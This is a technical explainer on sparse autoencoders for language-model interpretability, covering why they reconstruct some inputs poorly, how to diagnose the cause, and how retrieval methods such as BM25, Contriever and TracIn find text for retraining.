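# Retraining sparse autoencoders on the inputs they reconstruct poorly

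## Sparse autoencoders and the inputs they reconstruct badly

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, in terms that people can read. At every layer, the language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activation vector. The individual numbers mean little to a human reader. The SAE rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and many of the directions correspond to things people can name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

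An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and it does much worse on some inputs than on others. An SAE trained on English web pages may do well on news articles and badly on chat transcripts, a rare language or specialist literature. A blind spot is a kind of input on which the SAE reconstructs activations much worse than on typical text. The obvious remedy is to train the SAE further on the text it reconstructs badly. The training objective explains why this might work and why it might not.

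### From activation to features and back

The learned set has to be large because language models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions. They can do this by giving concepts directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement that researchers call superposition, and it works tolerably well as long as few concepts are present at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes toy models in which important concepts get a dimension to themselves, middling ones share, and the network drops the rest. (If the language model itself has dropped a concept, no SAE can bring it back. A blind spot concerns what the model does represent and the SAE fails to reproduce.)

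An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector x, multiplies it by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero. Out comes one number fᵢ for each entry in the dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder multiplies each fᵢ by that entry's direction dᵢ and adds everything up, together with a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The result x̂ is the reconstruction. A feature, called a "latent" in some papers, is one learned direction together with its activation value. Dictionaries commonly have tens of thousands to millions of features, many times the number of entries in x.

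Training adjusts the two halves so that x̂ comes close to x while few features are active. In the form that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, treat as the baseline, the loss on one activation is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared length of the difference between the original and the copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but that count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the loss uses the sum of the activations instead. This causes what Rajamanoharan and colleagues call shrinkage. With λ = 1, for example, a single feature whose correct value is 1 settles at 1/2, because lowering it to 1/2 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. The choice of λ is also a trade-off,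 since a high penalty loses information and a low one leaves features that are harder to interpret (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

A second design, the TopK SAE, removes the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used an encoder that keeps the k largest activations and sets all others to zero, and they trained the autoencoder on squared error alone. Every token gets k features, whether it is a comma or the name of an enzyme. A later variant, BatchTopK, picks the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so a difficult token can use more than k features. All of these designs minimise an average over the training tokens, which is the similarity relevant to blind spots.

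### Measuring the reconstruction

Suppose someone measures one SAE on two kinds of text and gets the following. All the figures are invented.

| | General web text | Specialist text |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance of activations from their mean | 200 | 200 |
| Average squared reconstruction error | 50 | 110 |
| Explained variance | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| L0 | 50 | 50 |
| Language model's own loss | 2.0 | 2.0 |
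| Spliced loss | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Loss with the activations set to zero | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Loss recovered | 96% | 80% |

L0 is the average number of features active per token. It measures sparsity, not quality, but the other figures are hard to compare without it because an SAE can reconstruct its input more easily with more active features.

Explained variance (EV) is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance, which gives 1 − 50/200 = 0.75 on the web text and 1 − 110/200 = 0.45 on the specialist text. A perfect copy scores 1, and always predicting the mean activation scores 0. On unfamiliar text, an SAE can score below 0. Dividing by the variance matters because raw squared error depends on the size of the activations. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that activations tend to be larger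 in later layers.

Definitions of EV differ in how they treat a constant error, which could matter here. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes the variance of the error in each coordinate, which ignores any constant offset. If an SAE's reconstructions were off by the same vector on every token of a new domain, that error would not lower this version of EV, but the version in the table would count it in full.

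Spliced loss tests whether the reconstruction keeps what the language model needs. The experimenter replaces the original activation with x̂ in the middle of the model's computation, lets the model carry on, and records its next-token loss. Loss recovered then puts the result on a scale from 0% (as bad as replacing the activation with zeros) to 100% (as good as the original):

loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − own loss) / (zeroed loss − own loss)

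On the specialist text this gives 1 − 1.6/8 = 80%, which makes the damage look smaller than it is. A rise of 1.6 in the loss (in natural-log units) means that the model gives the correct next token about a fifth of the probability it gave before, in the geometric mean. The score is high only because zeroing a layer harms the model so much that almost any replacement does better. Gao and colleagues criticized the score for this reason, using a real example. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4, yet the spliced model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Comparing the spliced loss directly with the model's own loss is safer.

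None of these figures measures whether the features mean anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by holding an entry for every possible activation, yet explain nothing. They consider a good balance of sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient, so they add tests such as sparse probing. This test starts with a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, and selects the one or few features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without it. It then measures how well a simple classifier can detect the concept from those features alone.

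### Why an average loss neglects rare inputs

The dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training adjusts them to lower the average loss. A feature lowers that average by the error it removes when it fires, multiplied by how often it fires.

As a hypothetical example, one candidate feature fires on one token in a million and removes 50 units of squared error each time, which lowers the average error per token by 0.00005. Another fires on one token in a hundred and removes 0.1 units each time, which lowers the average by 0.001. The common feature gets the slot in the dictionary because it lowers the average twenty times as much, even though the rare one removes 500 times as much error each time it fires. The rare feature would have to remove 1,000 units per occurrence to lower the average as much.

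Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) formalize this reasoning in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that each SAE feature helps represent only one true feature of the data and that true features do not overlap. The expected loss is then Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is how often true feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of SAE features assigned to it and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on it. In the simplest case, one SAE feature is enough for each true feature and all true features are equally large. The best dictionary with N SAE features then covers the N most frequent true features and ignores the rest. A wider dictionary also covers less frequent ones.

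Some true features may make this problem worse because they are curved families of directions rather than single directions. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by using more entries to cover a common family more finely. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single such feature took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million learned only 3 million features. They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. In some of their toy experiments, finer covering soon stopped helping, so the simulation is best read as a warning about what the objective permits.

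The assumption that features do not overlap is false for real models, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs without this assumption. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions packed into 100 dimensions, with frequencies spread over more than four orders of magnitude, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, which would be considered decent in practice. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

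Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the directions equally common, TopK found nearly every one, while the other three types found almost none at an EV of about 0.67. Some features are therefore missing because of how the SAE trains, and it isn't clear that any choice of text would supply them.

The best-known evidence from real models is still from Templeton and colleagues in 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest of their three dictionaries, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers then compared whether chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had features with how often each name appeared in text resembling the training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features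 (features that ever fire; about 12 million in the largest dictionary). By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

That is some eighty times more than their largest dictionary had. Training compute grows with the number of features times the number of training tokens, and the number of tokens has to grow too, because a feature forms only if it occurs enough times in the training data. Training would plausibly take more than a thousand times the compute they used. Waiting for dictionaries to become wide enough is therefore an unattractive way to deal with rare concepts, and this is much of the argument for targeted training data.

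The billion-feature figure has two qualifications. First, the SAE's training text resembled the language model's own, so the experiment could not separate concepts that are rare for the SAE from concepts that the model had learned poorly. Second, the reconstruction may still represent a concept without a dedicated feature by combining other features. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. One missing feature rarely creates a blind spot, but a blind spot is more likely in text that involves many missing features, such as a chemistry paper full of compounds that the training corpus hardly mentions, because the errors add up across tokens.

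### What a blind spot hides

Someone who uses an SAE to inspect a model draws conclusions from the list of active features. In a blind spot, this list still looks normal and has about the usual number of entries, but the rest of what the model represents is in the error x − x̂, which has no labels. The reader can then mistake the absence of a feature for the absence of the concept. For example, an auditor who looks for signs of deception in medical chats and finds no such feature active has learned little if the SAE reconstructs medical chats badly. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) makes this point about safety uses in general: the rare features may be the ones that represent risks or violations, and the average loss gives little weight to them. Blind spots also limit interventions, since nobody can switch off a feature that the dictionary does not contain.

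*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared how well image classes can be recognised from a network's raw representation and from combinations of SAE features. A linear classifier on the raw representation reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of about 0.998. The best combinations of features reached 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for an SAE with the older sparsity penalty. Part of the gap arises because the classifier had more supervision than the feature combinations, but the representation clearly contained the information, and the features gave only partial access to it.

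The usual quality metrics barely change when an SAE reconstructs only a small share of the text badly. If specialist text makes up 1% of the evaluation data for the SAE in the table, the average error rises from 50 to 50.6 and explained variance falls from 0.75 to 0.747. Detecting the problem requires measuring the suspect text separately. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), who call the problem "feature blindness", did this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* and found that one of their SAEs captured far less of the variance on Russian text than on the general web text it was trained on.

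### Repairs, and where the failure goes

If a sparse autoencoder neglects rare features because it minimizes average loss, changing the training data can change which features it learns. Suppose the feature that fires on one token in a million fires on one in a thousand in a well-chosen specialist corpus. Learning it would then lower the average loss on that corpus by 0.05, fifty times as much as learning the common feature would, so the autoencoder would use the slot for the rare feature instead.

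The repairs in use all start from a general SAE, one trained on broad web text. Full fine-tuning continues training all its weights on text from the blind spot, as Muhamed and colleagues did with passages retrieved from a large corpus. Mixing puts general text back into the training data to limit forgetting, the loss of reconstruction quality on earlier data caused by training on new data. Adding features means freezing the old dictionary and training either new entries beside it or a residual SAE, a second SAE that predicts the first one's reconstruction error. Reweighting makes hard examples (tokens or texts with unusually high reconstruction error) count for more in the loss, for instance with a tilted loss, which lets the examples with the highest error dominate.

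The arithmetic behind these repairs also gives reason to doubt them. A specialist corpus has its own common and rare features, and an SAE fine-tuned on it will again neglect the rare ones. If the number of slots stays fixed, the SAE may lose features that help reconstruct general text but rarely appear in the new corpus. Adding slots avoids that loss, but the new features may fit the phrasing and layout of the training passages and be of little use on other documents from the same field. A lower error on the text used for the repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. Judging it also requires testing the SAE on text it wasn't trained on, since the failure may only have moved to other inputs.

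## Deciding whether more training data can fix the failure

Training an SAE further on the text it reconstructs badly helps only if it failed because the text was unfamiliar. Other causes produce the same high error, and new text has no effect on some of them. Finding the cause first takes much less work than assembling a corpus.

| Cause of the high error | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A few tokens have extreme norms | The error, or nearly all the variance, lies in a tiny set of tokens or a single direction | Handle that direction outside the SAE |
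| The dictionary does not fit the new activations | A short trial fine-tune lowers the error on unseen documents of the same kind | New training text |
| Too few working features, or too small a k | SAEs with more features, or more active ones, do better on the same tokens | Add features, prevent dead ones, or raise k |
| Structure that a sparse linear dictionary captures poorly | The error barely falls with width, and a linear map cannot predict it from the activation | Another kind of dictionary |
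| Objective mismatch | Squared error is low but spliced loss is high | Train on the model's output as well |

A sensible procedure starts by setting aside some of the suspect documents for testing. The next step is to check for extreme norms, because a few huge activations can distort every later measurement. Comparing explained variance and spliced loss with their values on general text then shows whether the objective is at fault. If squared error itself is high, the next steps are to try any existing wider or less sparse SAEs for the same layer and to test whether a linear map can predict the error. The trial fine-tune comes last because it takes the most compute. Several causes can contribute to the error on one token, so the tests divide the error among causes and rarely identify just one. This sequence is a reasonable proposal but not a validated protocol, since the tests come from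 separate papers with other purposes.

### Tokens with extreme norms

In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first in a text, have activations far longer than all the others. These massive activations depend little on the text's content, and the model relies on them to attract attention from other tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on middle layers of ten models. The first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance.

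A single feature pointing in the direction of this component would be enough to reproduce it, but a group of features that each point partly in that direction, and whose other components cancel, reaches the same loss. TopK training doesn't penalize activation size, so it often produces such a group. On massive-activation tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active coefficients on such features, leaving about one for everything else the token represents.

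The dominant direction also distorts explained variance. Delisle and Tan call everything outside this direction content. If the direction holds a share w of the total variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the content is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content unexplained. An SAE with a near-perfect score can therefore still reconstruct the content of most text poorly.

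Delisle and Tan propose to bypass the component by subtracting it from each activation, training the SAE on the remainder, and adding the component back before the activation re-enters the language model. On held-out text, this reduced content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models, so most of the error remained in all of them. Some of the gain comes from the extra number that the bypass carries. With 63 features plus that number, the same total as the standard SAE, 99.4% of the gain remained in Qwen, compared with 68–80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B.

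The quick test is to drop tokens whose norm exceeds, say, ten times the median and measure again. For the public Qwen Scope SAEs, dropping about 0.8% of activations lowered the ratio of content error to total error (both as unexplained shares) to about 1.03, from a range of 92 to 220. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two other public collections, had ratios near 1 before any tokens were dropped. Dropping only the first token is less reliable. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

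### What adaptation can recover

Once the extreme tokens have been set aside, the most hopeful explanation is that the dictionary fits the old text but not the new text. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives how much error this mismatch adds in a simplified case, where the text stays similar but the language model changes because it trains repeatedly on its own output. The derivation uses only the statistics of the activations, so it applies equally when the model stays fixed and the text changes.

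They replace the SAE with a linear autoencoder. Let h be an activation with the mean subtracted and Σ = E[hhᵀ] its covariance matrix. The autoencoder keeps k perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix W, and reconstructs h as Ph, where P = WWᵀ projects onto those directions. What it misses is (I − P)h. Because I − P is also a projection, the squared length of the missing part is hᵀ(I − P)h, and its average over the data is

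L(P; Σ) = tr[(I − P)Σ] = tr(Σ) − tr(PΣ)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term tr(Σ) is the total variance, and tr(PΣ) is the part the autoencoder captures. The error is smallest when P keeps the k perpendicular directions with the most variance, which are the leading eigenvectors of Σ.

Now let P_old be the best projection for the old data and P_new the best one for the new data, whose covariance is Σ. If the old autoencoder stays in use on the new data, the avoidable part of its error is

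S = L(P_old; Σ) − L(P_new; Σ) = tr[(P_new − P_old)Σ]

Gupte and colleagues call S the staleness penalty. It cannot be negative, because P_new is by definition the best choice for the new data. The total error on the new data is S plus L(P_new; Σ), and retraining with the same number of directions can remove only S.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and an autoencoder keeps one direction. The coordinates have variances (3, 1) on the old data and (1, 3) on the new data.

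| Direction kept | Error on old data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate (best for old data) | 1 | 3 |
| Second coordinate (best for new data) | 3 | 1 |
| Halfway between them | 2 | 2 |
| Both coordinates | 0 | 0 |

In this example, adaptation removes 2 of the 3 units of error on the new data, so S = 2, but it adds 2 units on the old data. With a single feature, the two errors sum to 4 whatever the feature's direction, so training on a mixture of the two datasets only changes how that total is split between them. Adding a second feature eliminates the error on both datasets.

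You can't tell from the size of the error whether adaptation will help. Suppose the new variances are (5, 3) instead. The old direction again leaves an error of 3, and explained variance has fallen from 0.75 to 0.625, so this looks like a blind spot too. But the first coordinate is still the best one to keep, so S is 0 and fine-tuning would recover nothing. Gupte and colleagues write that "variance growth alone does not make a linear dictionary stale"; for that, the important directions have to turn. If the variances along the new main directions are 3 and 1, a turn by an angle θ gives S = 2 sin²θ, which is 0.5 for 30° and 2 for a right angle.

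A linear autoencoder with as many features as a real SAE would reconstruct everything perfectly. The SAE makes errors because only a few of its features can be active on each token. The linear model uses the same k directions for every token, while the SAE uses a different small set of features for each one, so k corresponds to neither the SAE's dictionary width nor its L0.

As a result, the linear penalty can be 0 even when an SAE is stale. For example, if the old activations all have length 1 and point in either direction along one of two axes, an SAE with four features and k = 1 reconstructs them perfectly. If the new activations have the same length but point in either direction along the diagonals, the best old feature for each one captures only half its squared length. Half the variance is then unexplained, and retraining would fix this completely. But the old and new covariance matrices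 are identical, so S would be 0 for a linear autoencoder.

The penalty also applies only to reconstruction. Rotating the kept directions within the space they span changes every feature but not the reconstruction. This may be why fine-tuning in the experiments of Gupte and colleagues restored reconstruction more fully than the usefulness of single features. They offer the linear model to explain the mechanism, not to predict the size of the effect. Measuring that size for a real SAE requires fine-tuning a copy on part of the suspect text and checking how much the error drops on held-out documents. Testing the same copy on general text shows how much of the gain came from reconstructing the old data less accurately.

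### Too few working features, or too small a k

If the trial fine-tune stops improving while the error is still high, the SAE may be too small for the text. Comparing it with SAEs of other widths and sparsity levels can test this, often without any training, because public collections such as Gemma Scope include several of each for some layers. If a wider SAE with the same L0 reconstructs the text better, the original SAE is probably missing features. If an SAE of the same width with a higher L0 does better, the tokens probably involve more features than the original can use at once, and raising k should help more than training on new text.

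Reconstruction can also fail because the encoder picks the wrong features from an adequate dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested for this by freezing the decoder and replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best features, holding L0 constant. For SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, the search reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5%. Running the same test on the poorly reconstructed inputs would show whether retraining only the encoder could be worthwhile.

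An SAE can also be smaller than its nominal width, because some features are dead, meaning that they never fire on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on different models and found almost no dead features for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They trace the difference to activation dimensions that have a large, nearly constant value on every token. (Massive activations, by contrast, appear on a few tokens only.)

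Before training, the offsets are zero, and feature i responds to an activation x with the number

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

where wᵢ is the feature's encoder direction and μ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, the second term can never lift the sum above zero and the feature is dead from the start. Simon and colleagues measure the danger by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a check on 100,000 activations, their formula gives the share of features that start out dead in this way as Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is practically none at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and about 42% at γ = 20. In a TopK SAE, still more features are dead because they never rank among the top k. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation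 between γ and the observed rates was 0.82 for features that stay below zero and 0.89 for those that never reach the top k.

More training revives dead features slowly. A dead feature receives no gradient, and one that stays below zero can recover only when the SAE's offset b moves towards the mean. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, b had covered only 50–70% of the distance after two million steps, and 75–90% of the features were still dead. Setting b to the centre of the activations before training avoids the problem. On ESM3, a protein model, a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73. Centring is not enough for a few layers because nearly all their variance lies in a handful of directions. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening for these layers, which rescales the activations to have equal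 variance in every principal direction.

Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, so dead features are unlikely to be the main cause of a blind spot in chat or medical text. Counting them is still useful and takes only a few minutes. New features trained on an old SAE's reconstruction error could also die, since the average error on a new domain may be far from zero.

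### Error that larger dictionaries leave behind

Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that a power law with an added constant best fitted the relationship between reconstruction error and dictionary width. Taken literally, the constant is the error that would remain in an infinitely wide SAE. Engels and colleagues call the unexplained variance "dark matter" and ask how much of it consists of ordinary features that the SAE has not yet learned.

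Their test is easy to repeat on a blind spot. They collected about 247,000 activations from general text for each model, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with public SAEs. For each SAE they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error x − x̂ from the activation x, and scored the prediction on activations they had held out. The predictable part is the linear error. The remaining share of the variance, the nonlinear error, is

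1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

where R² is the share of the variation in x that the corrected reconstruction x̂ + Bx explains. If the SAE lacks features that the model represents as directions, a linear map should be able to recover some of what they contribute. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. As width increased, the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers at a fixed L0 and declined somewhat in other layers. Wider SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as narrower ones.

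Suppose that adding Bx raises the explained variance from 0.45 to 0.80 in the invented example of specialist text. About 0.35 of the variance would then be a plausible target for new text or new features, but the remaining 0.20 would not.

The split between linear and nonlinear error is only a rough guide. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, 54% of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part remained unexplained, so the nonlinear part was only slightly harder to learn. The nonlinear part also shrank when more features could be active. The evidence therefore suggests that widening the dictionary at a given sparsity does little to reduce this error, at least over the widths trained so far. Neither a fitted constant nor a flat stretch of a curve proves that the error is irreducible.

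*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) argues that much of the linear error comes from training on text that is too broad. The paper compares SAEs trained on medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 models, with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance and had less linear error, and their remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear. One would expect this if new text can supply missing features but cannot remove the rest of the error. The paper also concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but its evidence doesn't establish this, since some error remains and the comparison covers a single domain.

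One possible explanation for the nonlinear part, proposed in *The Geometric Wall* (2026), is that activations lie on curved surfaces, which an SAE has to approximate with straight directions. In experiments on 150 artificial surfaces, a surface's number of dimensions determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and its curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The same ordering appeared in the six Gemma layers for which the paper could estimate a lower limit on the error.

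Widening an SAE reduces its error more slowly when the surface it has to cover has more dimensions. If an SAE covers a circle with n evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time, the worst squared error is sin²(π/n), or 15% of the squared length for n = 8 and 4% for n = 16. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter. On a ten-dimensional surface, the error falls as n^(−2/10), so a doubling removes only 13% of it. On a plot of error against width, that decline would be hard to tell from an error that had stopped falling. More text would not change the shape of the surface, although it might move the available directions to the region where the new text lies.

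### Low squared error, high spliced loss

Sometimes an SAE reconstructs one kind of text about as accurately as any other, but the language model still predicts that text much worse when it runs on the reconstruction. Squared error counts every direction equally, even though some directions affect the model's later layers more than others. A small error in a direction that determines the next token can therefore hurt predictions more than a large error in a direction those layers don't use. Training on more text with the same loss function is unlikely to be the best remedy, because the loss doesn't account for how much each direction affects the model's predictions.

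Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, changes the objective for the last 25 million training tokens. The new loss is

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the reconstruction shifts the model's next-token probabilities from the original ones. The weight α is the squared error divided by the KL, recomputed for every batch, so both terms count equally and the total stays on the scale of the old loss. The scale matters because any sparsity penalty keeps its previous setting.

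The short fine-tune closed 20–50% of the gap between the spliced loss and the model's own loss. In most settings it equalled or slightly beat SAEs trained on the combined loss from the start and took about half as long, but it did worse at k = 20, the sparsest setting. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights, which is a very small change, achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the damage seems to have a simple cause. Adapting the language model or adding a small correction after the SAE also helped, but combining such methods with the fine-tune added little.

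The features did not improve as consistently as the loss. On SAEBench, older SAEs with a sparsity penalty improved in sparse probing but got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, while TopK SAEs changed less in both directions. The fine-tune also used the Pile, a general corpus, so Karvonen's result shows that the objective can be at fault on ordinary text. Fine-tuning two copies of the SAE on the same suspect documents, one with each loss, and comparing their spliced loss on documents neither copy has seen would test whether the objective is also at fault for a blind spot.

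## Finding text to train on

When a trial fine-tune shows that new text would help, an investigator still has to find it. Large collections of chat text already exist, but for many other blind spots the investigator has only the few documents that revealed the problem. Muhamed and colleagues began their physics experiment with 9,200 tokens, slightly more than two training batches of 4,096. A fine-tune of 1,000 steps on those tokens alone would have used each one about 445 times.

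They instead used the tokens as a seed, a sample of the target text used to search a large general corpus for similar passages. This can even be the corpus the general SAE was trained on, since the search gathers passages that are thinly scattered there.

### Ranking candidate passages

The oldest of the three search methods they compared, BM25, matches words. It treats the seed as a query and scores each document by adding up, over the words t of the query,

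IDF(t) · n(t) · (k + 1) / (n(t) + k · (1 − b + b · length / average length))

Here n(t) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and IDF(t) is a weight that grows as fewer documents contain the word. The constants k and b are often set near 1.2 and 0.75. In a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, two multiply it by 1.375, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2, however often the word occurs. A page that mentions "boson", "lattice" and "Hamiltonian" once each will therefore outrank a page that repeats "energy" ten times.

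BM25 doesn't count synonyms as matches, so a seed about thermal conduction doesn't raise the score of a page on heat flow. It also doesn't separate subject from style. If the seed is made of research papers, documents that share their citation marks, notation and stock academic phrases score higher whatever they are about.

Contriever, the second method, is a neural network that compares texts more loosely, by meaning, after turning each one into a vector called its embedding. Muhamed and colleagues embedded the seed and the candidate documents, then kept the documents with the highest cosine similarity to the seed (the dot product of the two vectors divided by both lengths). *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), which introduced Contriever, compared it with BM25 on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests. BM25 was better at ranking the best documents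 in the top ten. Contriever was competitive on all but two of the datasets at getting relevant documents into the top hundred, which matters more to someone collecting millions of tokens. One exception consists of long documents and the other concerns COVID, so keyword search may still be the safer choice for some specialist subjects.

Neither method takes any account of the SAE. The third, TracIn, estimates how much training the SAE on a candidate would help it reconstruct the seed. Let z be the candidate, z′ the seed and L the SAE's loss. One step of gradient descent on z changes the weights from w to w − η∇L(z), where η is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on the seed falls by about

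L(z′; w) − L(z′; w − η∇L(z)) ≈ η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

Training on the candidate should lower the seed's loss if the dot product is positive and raise it if the dot product is negative (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) add up such products over a whole training run or a few saved checkpoints. In their test of the approximation on a small classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

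Muhamed and colleagues simplified the method by computing the dot product once, with the weights of the general SAE. Their score therefore predicts the first step of fine-tuning better than later steps. They also trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient. Garima and colleagues note that the formula should change for such optimizers.

For an SAE, part of the dot product has a simple form. Write e for the error x − x̂ on a candidate token and e′ for the error on a seed token. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the direction dᵢ is −2fᵢe, so all the decoder directions together contribute

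4 (Σ fᵢ fᵢ′)(e · e′)

This leaves out the encoder and the rule that keeps each direction at length 1. A candidate scores high if it activates the same features as the seed and the SAE's errors on both point the same way. So TracIn gives high scores to text on which the SAE makes the same mistake as on the seed, which is close to what we need for a repair.

A weakness of the formula is that the score grows with the length of the error. For the same alignment, a token with an error ten times as long gets ten times the score. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that outliers with very large gradients receive too much influence for this reason. In language models, tokens with extreme norms are the most likely outliers. Dividing each gradient by its length or dropping those tokens first would remove the effect.

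TracIn also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate has to be run through the language model and then backpropagated through the SAE. Muhamed and colleagues used BM25 or Contriever to cut the corpus to 1% of its size and applied TracIn only to what remained.

### The physics experiment

The researchers' general SAE had 16,384 features and read the residual stream (the running sum that each layer adds to) after block 12 of Gemma-2b, one of Google's small open models. They had trained it on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages. The seed came from physics papers on arXiv. They expanded the seed to 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText with each search method, then fine-tuned the SAE for 1,000 steps. As a control, they fine-tuned the same SAE on OpenWebText as a whole.

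The researchers ran one test on 4.8 million tokens of arXiv physics, the same kind of text as the seed, and another on 700,000 tokens of physics instructions, which are tasks and answers written for training chat models. The instruction set's name, arxiv-physics-instruct-tune-30k, suggests that its subject matter also comes from arXiv, so the second test mostly changes the format rather than the subject. For each method, the researchers tried eight sparsity penalties and three random seeds, and compared the spliced model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) over an L0 range of 60 to 140.

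On arXiv papers, the two selections reranked by TracIn did best, about equally well, followed by Contriever alone, BM25 alone, and then the control. The control also received further training, so the other selections' advantage over it must come largely from the choice of text. The retrieved text consisted of web pages, so some of what the SAE learned from them carried over to research papers.

The methods differed more on the instruction test. Contriever's selection still beat BM25's, which had done reasonably on arXiv papers but generalised badly to instructions. Training repeatedly on the seed documents had a similar effect, improving reconstruction of arXiv text but worsening reconstruction of instructions. Muhamed and colleagues suspect that repetition fits the SAE to the seed documents' template. BM25 selects text by shared wording, which would explain its failure in the same way, although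 they did not test that explanation.

The retrieval methods ranked in much the same order in a second experiment, on toxic text. The researchers used a seed of 4,072 tokens to retrieve 5.25 million tokens, then trained for 500 steps. Contriever with reranking did best, but only slightly better than Contriever alone. BM25 did worse than both, even with reranking. The researchers did not test this experiment's results in a second format. On this evidence, embedding retrieval without reranking is a sensible default, since reranking requires computing a gradient for every candidate and adds little when the first search is good.

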